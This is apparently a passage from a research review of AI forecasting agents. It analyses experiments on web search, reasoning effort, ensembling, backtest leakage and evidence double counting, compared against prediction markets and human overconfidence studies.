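The same averaging on the 76 questions gave the system 87% of the weight and did not improve on its score of 0.075. Alur and colleagues infer that the price added no useful information to their system's forecasts there. However, the model that had both search and the price also scored 0.075. If these are the same forecasts, they already included the price, and averaging it in again was unlikely to help.

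Neither of these averages shows how much of the benefit came from search, because the researchers did not repeat them with a system that could not search. Halawi and colleagues did, and their average of GPT-4's forecasts and the crowd's scored 0.148 when GPT-4 had read the news and 0.150 when it had not. Reading the news improved GPT-4's own score by 0.020 but improved the averaged score by only 0.002, a gain about the size of its standard error.

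Experiments on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from Kalshi markets, are consistent with this. The benchmark gives every model the same information, so differences in score between models reflect how they use it. For 100 events, the researchers gave models news and market data, only one of the two, or neither. On average, the models scored best with both and worst with neither, but they scored only slightly worse with market data alone than with both. Adding news made the scores vary less.

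When their prompts included the market price, the best models scored about as well as the market. Over 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. Betting $1 on each contract according to GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents on average, and none of the 23 models tested broke even.

### How long the market has been open

Lee and colleagues hid the price and varied the date instead. They chose 150 Kalshi markets, 30 in each of five subjects, all of which resolved after October 2025. Ten models forecast each market at five points in its life, with and without search, which gave 15,000 forecasts. The table averages the ten models' skill scores at each point:

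| Share of market's life elapsed | Without search | With search | Gain from search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| 25% | −0.41 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | −0.73 | −0.49 | 0.23 |
| 75% | −1.01 | −0.67 | 0.34 |
| 99% | −2.30 | −1.11 | 1.18 |

Search improved every model's overall skill score, by between 0.14 and 0.59, but it worsened the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. Three of those six were at the earliest date, when there was the least news to find, and none were at the last. For example, GPT-5.2 beat the market by more without search (+0.125) than with it (+0.085) just after markets opened. Lee and colleagues report no margins of error, so some of the six could be due to chance.

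Search helped most just before markets closed, which is also when the models trailed the market by the most. A model without search has no information about recent events, so it falls further behind as they accumulate. Search closes part of that gap, but traders follow the news continuously and still do better. Searching near the close is therefore most useful to an agent that can't see the market price, since one that can see it should usually copy it. The skill score magnifies small gaps on questions that are nearly settled, so the measured gain from search grows faster than the actual gain.

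At the earliest date, four models beat the market when they could search, led by Claude Opus 4.5 at +0.167. Lee and colleagues suggest that few people have traded by then, so a model can find public evidence that the price does not yet reflect. This matches the theory that research helps most when a market is new.

Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Prophet Arena, where several models beat the market long before an event resolved but fell behind it in the last hours. They excluded forecasts from the final three hours because those mainly measure who gets the news first.

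### How settled the question looks

The models also did best when the price was near 0.50. On markets priced between 0.40 and 0.60, seven of the ten models beat the price when they could search, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score of +0.301. On markets priced below 0.10 or above 0.90, all ten did worse than the price, with skill scores from −0.69 to −1.68.

Claude's large disagreements with the market followed the same pattern. When its forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points, it did better than the market in 81% of cases where the price was near 0.50, but in only 20% of cases where the price was near 0 or 1. If a search-based forecast contradicts a price near 0 or 1, the agent has probably missed something.

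Hedging makes the losses on settled questions worse. In one example from Alur and colleagues, o3 estimated that a 14-year-old swimming record had a 0.13% chance of being broken in any given week. It put the chance that the record would survive the month at 98%, then lowered this to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Halawi and colleagues found that their system rarely gave low probabilities, which they attribute to safety training. More searching would not correct this hedging, because the model already has the evidence and gives it too little weight.

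The advantage on uncertain questions may be smaller than it looks. Halawi and colleagues found the same advantage on one set of questions, where their system scored 0.199 and the crowd 0.246 (lower is better) when the crowd's forecast was between 0.30 and 0.70. On a fresh set, the scores were 0.238 and 0.240. Lee and colleagues had no second set, but their largest skill scores would probably shrink on new questions too.

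### Subjects

The value of search depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | Models that search helped | Average change in skill score | Models that beat the market with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macroeconomics | 10 of 10 | +0.96 | 3 |
| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 | 2 |
| Financial markets | 5 of 10 | +0.07 | 0 |
| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 | 0 |

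The largest loss was GPT-5.2's on politics. Without search, it relied on what it had learned in training and almost matched the market, with a skill score of −0.005. With search, its skill score fell to −0.484, which means its Brier score was nearly one and a half times the market's.

One possible explanation from Lee and colleagues is that useful evidence on politics is hard to find on the public web. For sports and economic data releases, by contrast, bookmakers and analysts publish their expectations. In a football example from Yang and colleagues, the search results included betting odds. An agent that finds such odds has in effect found a market price, even if the experimenter has hidden the Kalshi price. Part of the gain on sports may therefore come from copying other forecasters rather than from the agent's own research.

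Yang and colleagues report nearly the opposite for politics, where news sources seemed to add more useful context than they did on sports and entertainment. Their evidence is thin because they drew their 100 events at random from a collection that was 76% sports and 7% politics, so only about seven would have been political. But Lee and colleagues had only 30 markets per subject, so GPT-5.2's 150 political forecasts share 30 outcomes, and a few surprising results could account for much of its loss. For macroeconomics, the difference from other subjects is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but a rule against searching on politics would need more evidence.

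The type of question also explains why the overall gain on the 498 forecasts was so small. Search improved the score by 0.009 on the whole set but by 0.031 on the 76 questions from markets and forecasting sites. If the two tests used comparable runs, the gain on the other 422 forecasts was only about 0.005. Those forecasts all came from data series, such as chess ratings and protest counts, where a good forecast depends mostly on the series itself.

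### Why counting searches is misleading

In the data from Lee and colleagues, Claude's skill score was highest when it made 4 to 7 searches, fell to about zero (+0.007) at 8 to 12, and turned negative beyond that. Claude may have searched more on harder questions, so these results don't establish that an agent should stop after seven searches.

The drug example shows how this could produce the same pattern even if every search helps. Suppose a forecaster checks one journal, and checks a second only if the first carries a report. In 62% of cases, the forecaster stops after one journal, with a forecast of 0.10 and an expected Brier score of 0.087. In the other 38%, the forecaster checks both journals and has an expected score of 0.153. Sorting these forecasts by the number of journals checked would show much worse scores when the forecaster checked both. Yet if the forecaster had stopped after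 one journal in those cases, the expected score would have been 0.233, so the second journal improved it by 0.080.

Claude's results when it searched little also fit this explanation. Its worst skill score by far, −0.811, came from the 48 forecasts for which it made one to three searches. If more searching made its forecasts worse, these should have been among its best. Claude may have searched little when the answer seemed obvious, and on such questions even slight hedging produces a very low skill score.

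Comparing questions by number of articles leads to a similar mistake. On their first set of questions, Halawi and colleagues found that their system did better when it had more relevant articles, and even beat the crowd. On the fresh set, it scored 0.175 when it had at least five articles and 0.179 overall. But the crowd also scored better on the questions with at least five articles, and the gap between the system and the crowd did not shrink. Questions that get a lot of news coverage may be easier to forecast.

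### How leakage inflates the value of search

Most of these experiments are backtests, in which even a little leakage can greatly change the measured benefit of search. Suppose that, without leakage, a forecaster would score 0.123 whether or not it searched. If searches revealed the outcomes of 7% of the questions and the forecaster answered those with certainty, its average score would fall to 0.123 × 0.93 = 0.114. This drop of 0.009 is as large as the gain from the best service in the comparison of search services.

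Alur and colleagues found that later information got past a date filter in two main ways. Some pages contain live data. When they asked one service for the share price of Tapestry, a fashion company, as of July 21, 2024, it returned a July 2025 price from a widget on the page. Other pages change after publication. A search about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi's rating, with the same cutoff date, returned a passage saying he had passed 2800 in December 2024. The researchers blocked pages that often caused such leaks, including Wikipedia pages on chess players.

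To estimate how much leakage remained, they had a language model check 4,411 search responses, and it flagged 236. They also checked 502 responses by hand and found real leaks in 16 of the 81 that the model had flagged and 9 of the 421 that it had not. From these figures they estimate that 1.65% of all responses leaked.

The true figure may be nearer 3%. The hand-checked sample contained about three times the usual share of flagged responses, so it overstates the share of leaks the model catches. If the model missed leaks in 9 of every 421 unflagged responses, it missed about 89 in the full set, not the 26 the researchers estimate.

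They also tested whether leakage changed their results. Removing every flagged response raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 0.5 on every question with five or more flagged responses raised it to 0.1166. Both changes are less than a tenth of the gain from search, which is good evidence that the leaks the model caught did not produce that gain. Neither test could remove the leaks the model missed.

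A low leak rate per search can still affect many questions. If each response had a 1.65% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak on a question would be 15% after ten searches and 56% after fifty. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the real percentages would be lower.

Models also differ in how often they run into leaks. OpenAI's open-weight model OSS-120b appeared to beat the market price on the busier markets, scoring 0.108 against 0.111, but 17% of its searches leaked information about the event, and these searches affected 57% of the questions. Alur and colleagues call its performance a "mirage." Ranking models on that test without checking for leakage would have favored the model that was best at finding leaked answers.

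The choice of forecast date can leak information too. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline resolves early only if it happens. Halawi and colleagues point out that choosing a forecast date by counting back from the day the question resolved therefore reveals something about the answer, so they set their dates from the posted deadline. For the busier markets, Alur and colleagues chose forecast dates using the actual resolution date, but told the forecaster only the posted deadline.

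Lee and colleagues relied on date filters, which Tao and colleagues found could fail badly. The models' poor results near the close suggest that outright leaks were uncommon, since a model that had found the outcome would have easily beaten the market. But leaks may still have contributed to the better results on young and uncertain markets, where knowing the outcome would help most.

### A live test

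A test on events that have not happened yet avoids the problem. From August 15 to 21, 2025, Alur and colleagues drew 250 open markets a night at random from about 1,500 and ran their system on them with and without search. They hid the prices and blocked the main prediction-market sites. By August 26, 64 of the markets had closed:

| Forecast | Brier score on 64 closed markets |
| --- | --- |
| System with search | 0.100 |
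| Market price | 0.111 |
| System without search | 0.361 |

With only 64 questions, the gap between the system with search and the market is too small to be meaningful. Running the system with search rather than without it makes a very large difference, which leakage can't explain.

But a score of 0.361 is much worse than the 0.25 the system would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Its typical forecast was 60 percentage points away from the outcome, so it was often confident and wrong. The training data for o3 ended more than a year before these markets opened, and the model evidently did not allow for how much might have changed. If the researchers left the final formula switched on, it would have made the score worse, because it pushes a forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 further from the truth.

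Part of the measured value of search therefore comes from correcting overconfidence in the system without search. If that system had always answered 0.5, search would have improved the score by 0.15 instead of 0.26, still far more than in any of the backtests. The live markets closed within days, a time horizon over which recent news matters most, whereas many of the earlier questions concerned data series over weeks or months.

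For 1,750 markets that were still open, the researchers compared the forecasts with the current price instead of the outcome. The average squared gap was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it, so search reduced the typical gap from about 30 percentage points to 23. This is weaker evidence that search improved accuracy, because the measure counts every disagreement with the market as an error, even if the system was right.

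## Experiments that vary reasoning effort, runs and researchers

An agent that already searches can do more work on a question by reasoning at higher effort, answering it several times, or reading reports from several researcher models instead of one. Experiments that vary these factors usually find much smaller effects than experiments that switch search off, and small effects are easy to misread.

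Suppose extra work improves the Brier score by 0.007 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions. With 30 questions, the standard error of the average gain would be 0.018, so the gain would probably not be statistically significant. With 400 questions, the standard error would be 0.005, and the gain would still often not be significant. It would take about 800 questions for the gain to reach two standard errors.

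"No significant difference" can mean that the extra work has no useful effect, or that the test was too small to detect one. Only a narrow confidence interval around zero supports the first interpretation. To show that extra work does harm, the whole interval has to lie below zero.

### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

Murphy built the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, an agent that keeps a written record of its beliefs. The record contains a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and any open questions, and the model rewrites it after each search or page read. The agent takes up to ten steps before it submits a forecast, and it has tools that fetch data such as share prices. The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

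Murphy tested the agent on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as share prices and temperatures. Most of the data-series questions cover several dates, so there were 791 forecasts to score. Murphy ran each version of the agent five times per question and left the market price out of the prompt. The table gives the full agent's Brier Index and how much it changed when Murphy altered one component. Changes marked "(n.s.)" were not statistically significant.

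| Version | Market questions | Data-series questions | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full agent, high reasoning effort | 77.1 | 61.8 | 69.4 |
| Medium reasoning effort | +0.4 (n.s.) | −0.1 (n.s.) | +0.2 (n.s.) |
| No data tools | +2.0 | −2.8 | −0.4 (n.s.) |
| Weaker model (Gemini 3 Flash) | −3.8 | −0.8 (n.s.) | −2.3 |
| No belief record | −2.5 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| Five searches sent at once | +1.7 (n.s.) | −9.2 | −3.8 |
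| No search | −8.4 | −0.7 (n.s.) | −4.6 |

Lowering the reasoning effort from high to medium made no measurable difference. This rules out a large benefit from high effort, but not a small one. On market questions, a change of 1.7 points was not significant and a change of 2.0 points was, so the test could have missed a difference of about a point in either direction.

Murphy ran an earlier test on 113 Metaculus questions, using a logarithmic score on which always answering 0.5 earns 0 and a perfect forecaster earns 100. High effort scored 39.5 and medium effort 37.5. This difference was much smaller than the margin of error of about 15 points either way on each score, and it disappeared on the larger set.

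Removing search had the largest effect, nearly all of it on market questions, where the Brier score rose from about 0.052 to 0.098. Search made little difference on questions about data series, as in the earlier experiments.

Removing the belief record lowered performance by 3.0 points, more than switching to the weaker model in the table did. The agent without the record could run the same searches and read the same pages, so most of the drop probably came from misusing evidence. Some may have come from choosing worse searches, since the record also lists what the agent still needs to find out.

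Sending five searches at once lowered the agent's score only on data-series questions, where it barely needed search. It scored 51.9 on them, well below the 59.8 that Gemini scored with no search or tools, so it probably handled the data badly in some other way. On market questions, where search matters, sending the searches together did no measurable harm. Murphy takes the overall loss as evidence that an agent should read each result before choosing the next search, but this pattern makes the loss harder to interpret.

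The agent rarely used all ten of its steps. It averaged 6.7 steps on Polymarket questions and 3.8 on questions about economic data, so a higher limit would probably have changed little.

When Murphy added the market price to the prompt and a final calibration step, the system scored 85.2 on market questions, compared with 81.5 for the price alone. None of four other leading systems beat the price by a significant margin. The comparison may favour the agent, because ForecastBench typically records its reference values about ten days before forecasts are due. If the market prices came from the same snapshot, the agent could read about ten days of news that the price did not reflect.

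### From one run to five

Averaging five runs scored 1.2 points higher than a single run, but only 0.2 points higher than averaging three. Returns clearly diminish within five runs, though Murphy sees no sign of this. The gains match the formula given earlier, in which the error that differs between runs is divided by the number of runs. Averaging three runs removes two thirds of that error, and averaging five removes another 13% of the original amount. By the same formula, an unlimited number of runs would score only about 0.3 points higher than five.

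All of these gains are statistically significant, but that means little because the Brier score of an averaged forecast can't be worse than the average score of the individual runs. If two runs forecast 0.2 and 0.6 and the event happens, their scores of 0.64 and 0.16 average 0.40, while their mean forecast of 0.4 scores 0.36. The only open question is whether the gains are worth the cost. Running the agent five times on all 400 questions cost about $230, or about 12 cents per question for each run, so four extra runs cost about 46 cents a question. They improved the Brier score by about 0.009 on market questions and 0.005 on data-series questions.

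To test a mix of models, Murphy added runs by Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash to those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the score on ForecastBench fell with each addition. Both added models were weaker, and their forecasts were very similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro's, perhaps because all three had the same prompts and search engine. On the 113 Metaculus questions, the models disagreed more. Adding Kimi K2 raised the logarithmic score from 34.6 to 37.1, and adding Gemini 3 Flash as well lowered it to 35.0, but these differences are well within the noise.

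Murphy also tried giving the reasoning from all five runs to a final model that could search further, as Alur and colleagues do with their supervisor model. This approach did worse than a simple average. Murphy calls the experiment brief, so it is weak evidence against pooling the runs' findings, but it shows that a final model can fail to use them well.

### Several researchers instead of one

The blog post *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting* describes a small test by a competitor in Metaculus's forecasting tournament for AI agents. In the competitor's agent, a researcher model searches the web and a separate model reads the research and makes the forecast. In one version, GPT-5-mini did one search run. In another it did three, and in a third, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did one each.

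The competitor ran the three versions on 30 Metaculus questions and measured how far each forecast was from the site's human crowd forecast. The versions did not differ detectably (p = 0.9; chance alone would produce differences at least this large 90% of the time). Averaging five forecasts made from the same research helped slightly with one researcher and made no detectable difference with three.

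All three versions also made the same three large errors, which the competitor attributes mainly to misunderstanding how Metaculus resolves questions. One question asked whether export restrictions on AI software would be implemented. The US government had published a rule in January 2025 and rescinded it in May. Every model counted that rule, but if it had counted, the question would already have resolved. Adding researchers can't correct this kind of mistake, because they would only find the same rule.

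A single call to GPT-5-mini, which did its own searching and forecasting, came significantly closer to the crowd's forecasts than the versions with separate researchers, and a single call to the stronger GPT-5.1 came closer still. The competitor concludes that the test rules out any substantial gain from several researchers, but 30 questions are too few to rule out a gain as large as the one from averaging five runs.

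The statistical test was also weaker than necessary because it compared the versions' scores as if each had answered different questions, which counted differences in question difficulty as noise. In the data from Murphy, the choice of question accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. A test that ignored this would need nearly three times as many questions to detect the same effect.

A bigger problem is that the competitor scored forecasts against the crowd's, because waiting for outcomes would have taken months. An agent that used a fact the crowd had missed would therefore score worse, even though finding such facts is the main reason to add researchers. The post also doesn't mention any step to stop the models from finding the crowd's forecasts on Metaculus, so the better versions may have scored higher partly by copying them.

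However, agent builders in the autumn 2025 tournament who used more research providers tended to get higher total scores (r = 0.42), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses. The number of providers accounts for about 18% of the variation in scores. This is only a correlation, and builders who pay for several providers probably also work harder on the rest of their agent. No single search provider gave a significant advantage.

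In *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, a survey from spring 2026, several of the 37 builders who offered advice reported that their agents got worse after they added roles and structure. Many had not been able to run controlled tests.

### Fewer searches with a plan

AuditForecast, an agent built by Cao and colleagues, plans its research before doing most of it. It first looks for a formula that gives a base probability, such as a standard model of share-price movements, and then searches for the numbers the formula needs. Next it looks for evidence the formula leaves out and multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece. The comparison agent searches and reasons freely, then states a probability. Both agents forecast live questions that resolved within a week, in April and May 2026, so leakage was not a concern.

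Cao and colleagues ran AuditForecast and the free-form agent on 90 Polymarket questions, using GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The free-form agent did much worse at low effort. AuditForecast's score changed little with effort, and it beat both the free-form agent and the market price at all three settings. It also made far fewer searches than the free-form agent at medium and high effort. More reasoning thus seems to make up for not having a plan, and an agent with a plan needs less of it.

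A further test, on 37 events, varied whether the agent chose its formula before or after searching. When it chose the formula first, it made 11.7 searches per question, and its base probability had a Brier score of 0.080. When it searched first, it made 23.9 searches per question, and the Brier score was 0.088. With so few events, the difference in score could be chance, but the test suggests that the agent could do without half of its searches, at least when it knew what it was looking for.

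Cao and colleagues also compared AuditForecast with three deep-research agents, which plan long investigations and browse dozens of pages. On 142 Polymarket questions, AuditForecast had the best Brier score, the lowest cost and the fewest searches. Two of the agents were OpenAI products built on the older o3 and o4-mini models, so their worse scores may reflect weaker models. The third, an open-source agent, also scored worse, even though it ran GPT-5.4, the same model as AuditForecast.

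One of the questions was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. They had closed at $297.84 the day before. These are the four forecasts:

| Agent | Searches | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini deep research | 33 | 0.75 |
| o3 deep research | 24 | 0.45 |
| Open-source agent with GPT-5.4 | 21 | 0.43 |
| AuditForecast with GPT-5.4 | 12 | 0.19 |

The shares closed below $300. The o4-mini agent's report focused on a record high from May 13 and never mentioned the previous day's close. The o3 agent found that close, calculated that the shares had to rise by about 0.7%, and assumed that daily moves have a standard deviation of about 1%. Those figures imply a chance of about 24%, but the agent estimated 30–40% and then raised its forecast to 0.45. AuditForecast's formula gave 0.24, which the agent lowered to 0.19, partly because the shares had repeatedly risen above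 $300 during the day and then closed below it. One chosen example can't show which agent is better overall, but here the o3 agent already had the numbers it needed and made an arithmetic error that more searching would not have fixed.

AuditForecast also beat the market price on several sets of questions. These are the Brier scores:

| Model and market | Free-form agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
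| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.117 |

AuditForecast beat the market price in four of the six comparisons. Of the 562 Polymarket questions that GPT-5.4 answered, 369 asked whether a value would cross a threshold. Many of these depended on the same few days of trading, so a single rally could decide a lot of them, and the table contains much less evidence than 562 independent questions would provide. On questions about share prices, the formula's base probability beat the market price before the agent added any other evidence. Such a formula needs little more than the current share price and a measure of volatility,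 so Polymarket's prices on these questions may be poor.

Cao and colleagues also examined the agent's written factors to see how it used what it found. A language model compared the factors with later events and judged that 73% pointed in the right direction. The agent overstated a factor's importance much more often than it understated it. It also left out evidence it had found. For example, news of a ceasefire involving Iran drove a broad market rally. The agent often mentioned this news in its search summaries, but included the ceasefire as a factor in only about half of its share-price forecasts for April 22, 2026.

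### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

None of these forecasting experiments shows that more reasoning made forecasts worse. The clearest evidence that it can do harm comes from other tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models get less accurate as they reason for longer. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned at length. It kept returning to the irrelevant numbers and trying to use them. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable.

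In a task closer to forecasting, models predicted students' grades from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours when it answered without reasoning, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Some of the other models showed no clear trend, and one, Qwen3-32B, improved. The harm mostly disappeared when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades. Looking up how comparable past cases turned out might protect a forecasting agent in a similar way.

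Gema and colleagues studied the length of reasoning in two ways. They either asked for a given reasoning budget, or set no budget, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. On logic puzzles without a set budget, every model did worse in its longer answers. When the researchers set the budget, five of the nine models showed no clear trend. They conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when no budget is set.

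Another explanation is that a model writes more after it has already gone wrong. The longest answers often came from attempts to resolve contradictions, which fits this explanation. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but it does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. The results with set budgets are better evidence on whether extra reasoning does harm, and they are more mixed.

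Gema and colleagues also chose tasks that would produce this effect. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate as their reasoning got longer. The study shows that extra reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested models on statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The reports label many statements with the scientists' confidence, from low to very high. The researchers removed the label and asked the model to guess it. They varied the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens:

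| Reasoning budget | Correct labels, out of 300 statements |
| --- | --- |
| None | 41.7% |
| Best, between 64 and 192 tokens | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% |

The model got ten more statements right with the best reasoning budget, a small one, than with no reasoning. That difference is about one standard error and could be chance. The fall to 35.7% at a medium budget is larger and probably real, although picking the lowest point of a noisy curve exaggerates it. At the maximum budget, the model was exactly as accurate as with no reasoning. The paper's conclusion that longer reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration oversimplifies these results.

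Lacombe and colleagues also use "calibration" differently from forecasters. They compare the average confidence that the model attributes to the scientists with the average in the actual labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated the scientists' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 reasoning tokens. This increase does not show that the model's own probabilities got worse.

Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, and the researchers conclude that access to information matters more than depth of reasoning. But the published reports print the confidence label right after each statement, so a search can find the answer itself, much as a search in a backtest can find the outcome.

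### Confidence that grows faster than accuracy

Longer reasoning can also make a model more confident in an answer without improving the answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examines questions that models answered wrongly at every level of reasoning effort. On these, o3-mini's calibration error rose by 7 percentage points from low to high effort, and Claude's rose by 2. Since every answer was wrong, any increase in confidence made calibration worse. But this selection excludes questions on which longer reasoning corrected a wrong answer, so the result does not show that high effort did harm overall.

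*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) defines the overconfidence gap at a given reasoning budget as the model's average stated confidence minus its accuracy, measured over all the questions. A forecaster can become more overconfident by this measure and still make better forecasts. If a model answers yes-or-no questions and always states the same confidence in its answer, its Brier score follows from the formula given earlier, with its accuracy as the correct probability and its confidence as the stated one. If more reasoning raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70 and confidence from 0.65 to 0.80, the gap doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, but the Brier score improves from 0.243 to 0.220. If accuracy had stayed at 0.60 while confidence rose to 0.80, the score would have worsened to 0.280. The change in overconfidence alone therefore doesn't show whether the forecasts improved.

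Training affects whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports tests on models that reason about audio. The untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning got longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave unstable results. When the researchers also rewarded the reasoning process, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1% and moved it to 35–40 tokens of reasoning.

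Results on models from 2025 may not apply to newer ones. In the 2026 forecasting tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well at medium and high effort, within the margin of error, while a free-form agent using GPT-5.4 did much worse at low effort. Neither test kept the search results fixed as effort changed. The free-form agent also searched more at higher effort, so some of its improvement may have come from new evidence rather than longer reasoning.

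## Evidence that makes forecasts worse

In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.2 without search almost matched the market on political questions, but it fell far behind when it could search. According to Good's theorem, a forecaster can't expect extra evidence to make its forecasts worse if its probabilities are right and it updates by Bayes' rule. So unless GPT-5.2's decline was due to chance, the model must have misjudged the evidence it found.

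### Counting one report twice

Suppose the second trade journal only reprints what the first one publishes. The correct forecast is then still 0.63 after a report and 0.10 without one, but a forecaster who thinks the journals are independent moves to 0.87 or 0.03. The table shows what happens as the forecaster counts more copies of the first journal:

| Times counted | Forecast with a report | Forecast without one | Expected Brier score | Expected log score (bits, lower is better) |
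| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.143 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.168 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.190 | 1.13 |
| Many | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.200 | No limit |

Counting one copy of the first journal as new evidence loses more than a third of the Brier gain from reading it. With many copies, the score approaches 0.200, close to the 0.210 of a forecaster who did no research. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily, and by that measure counting the journal three times is already worse than never reading it. At a forecast of 0.87, the distributor would place the same losing order it placed when it overreacted to a single report.

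Copies do more damage when the original evidence is weak, so ten web pages that repeat one vague rumour can do far more harm than ten that repeat a good source. The weak journal from the earlier example prints its report before 55% of approvals and 45% of refusals. Counting that report once improves the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.208, but counting it three times worsens the score to 0.215, and counting it ten times to 0.314.

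Two reports about the same event are rarely exact copies or fully independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites a formula for the cases in between. If k sources have normally distributed errors with equal variance and correlation ρ, they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. With ρ = 0.5, five sources are worth 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than 2. The same arithmetic limits the gain from averaging repeated runs.

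A forecaster often can't tell whether two reports that agree have a common origin. Counting them as one usually does less harm than counting them as two. In the drug example, counting them as one raises the expected Brier score by 0.015 if the journals were independent, while counting a copy as independent raises it by 0.025.

Language models seem to make some allowance for repeated evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most models are sensitive to some forms of dependence between sources. But the models also changed the weight they gave a message according to its claimed source, even when nothing in the conversation confirmed the claim. They adopted another system's error more often when it matched an answer they already found plausible. Three researcher models that use the same search index may therefore seem to provide three independent pieces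 of evidence when they provide closer to one.

Double counting breaks the theorem's guarantee because the forecaster uses the wrong probabilities. It assumes the second journal would carry the report in 20% of refusals, regardless of what the first printed, but in fact the second always carries the report if the first does.

### People who receive more information

A forecaster who counts copies as new evidence becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Psychologists have found much the same pattern in people. In a 1965 study, reprinted as Oskamp's *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1982), 32 psychologists read a case file in four sections, each covering a different period of one person's life. After each section, they answered the same 25 questions about the person's personality. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) reports that their confidence rose strongly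 while their accuracy hardly changed.

In a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic described a similar test with eight expert horse-race handicappers. From a list of 88 facts about a horse's record, each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 they would most want to know. They then predicted 40 past races with each of the four amounts of information, without knowing the horses' identities.

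Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) reported three more studies in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*. In one, college football experts predicted games between unnamed teams. The experts started with six performance statistics for each team and received six more at a time until they had 30.

The handicappers' figures in the table are from Collins, in *Additional information*, and the football figures are from The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). The last column is the Brier score each group would get if its members always stated the group's average confidence.

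| Group | Items of information | Correct | Confidence | Implied Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handicappers | 5 | 17% | 19% | 0.142 |
| Handicappers | 10 | 17% | 24% | 0.146 |
| Handicappers | 40 | 17% | Over 30% | At least 0.158 |
| Football experts | 6 | 63% | 68% | 0.236 |
| Football experts | 30 | 67% | 79% | 0.236 |

The extra 24 statistics raised the football experts' accuracy in picking winners by 4 points, but raised their confidence by 11. By this rough calculation, the added overconfidence cancelled the whole gain in their score. If they had stayed only 5 points overconfident, as they were at the start, their score would have improved to about 0.224.

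The handicappers chose the facts they thought most useful first, so unsurprisingly the rest added little, but they mistakenly treated the rest as though it had added a lot. Three of the eight became less accurate with more information and two became more accurate, but each handicapper picked only about seven winners in 40 races, so these individual changes could easily be due to chance. With more information, the handicappers also changed their rankings more often when they judged the same race twice, according to an extract from the talk in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020).

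Tsai and colleagues suggest that people fail to allow for their limited ability to use extra information. People's confidence depends on how much they have read and not enough on how strongly it favours one answer, so they are not updating by Bayes' rule, which Good's theorem assumes.

Extra information can also lower accuracy. Collins describes an experiment in which people predicted professional basketball games less accurately when they saw the team names as well as the statistics. In a real betting test, *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) found that fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped them. Withholding the names helped, but only because the experimenters knew which information was misleading people.

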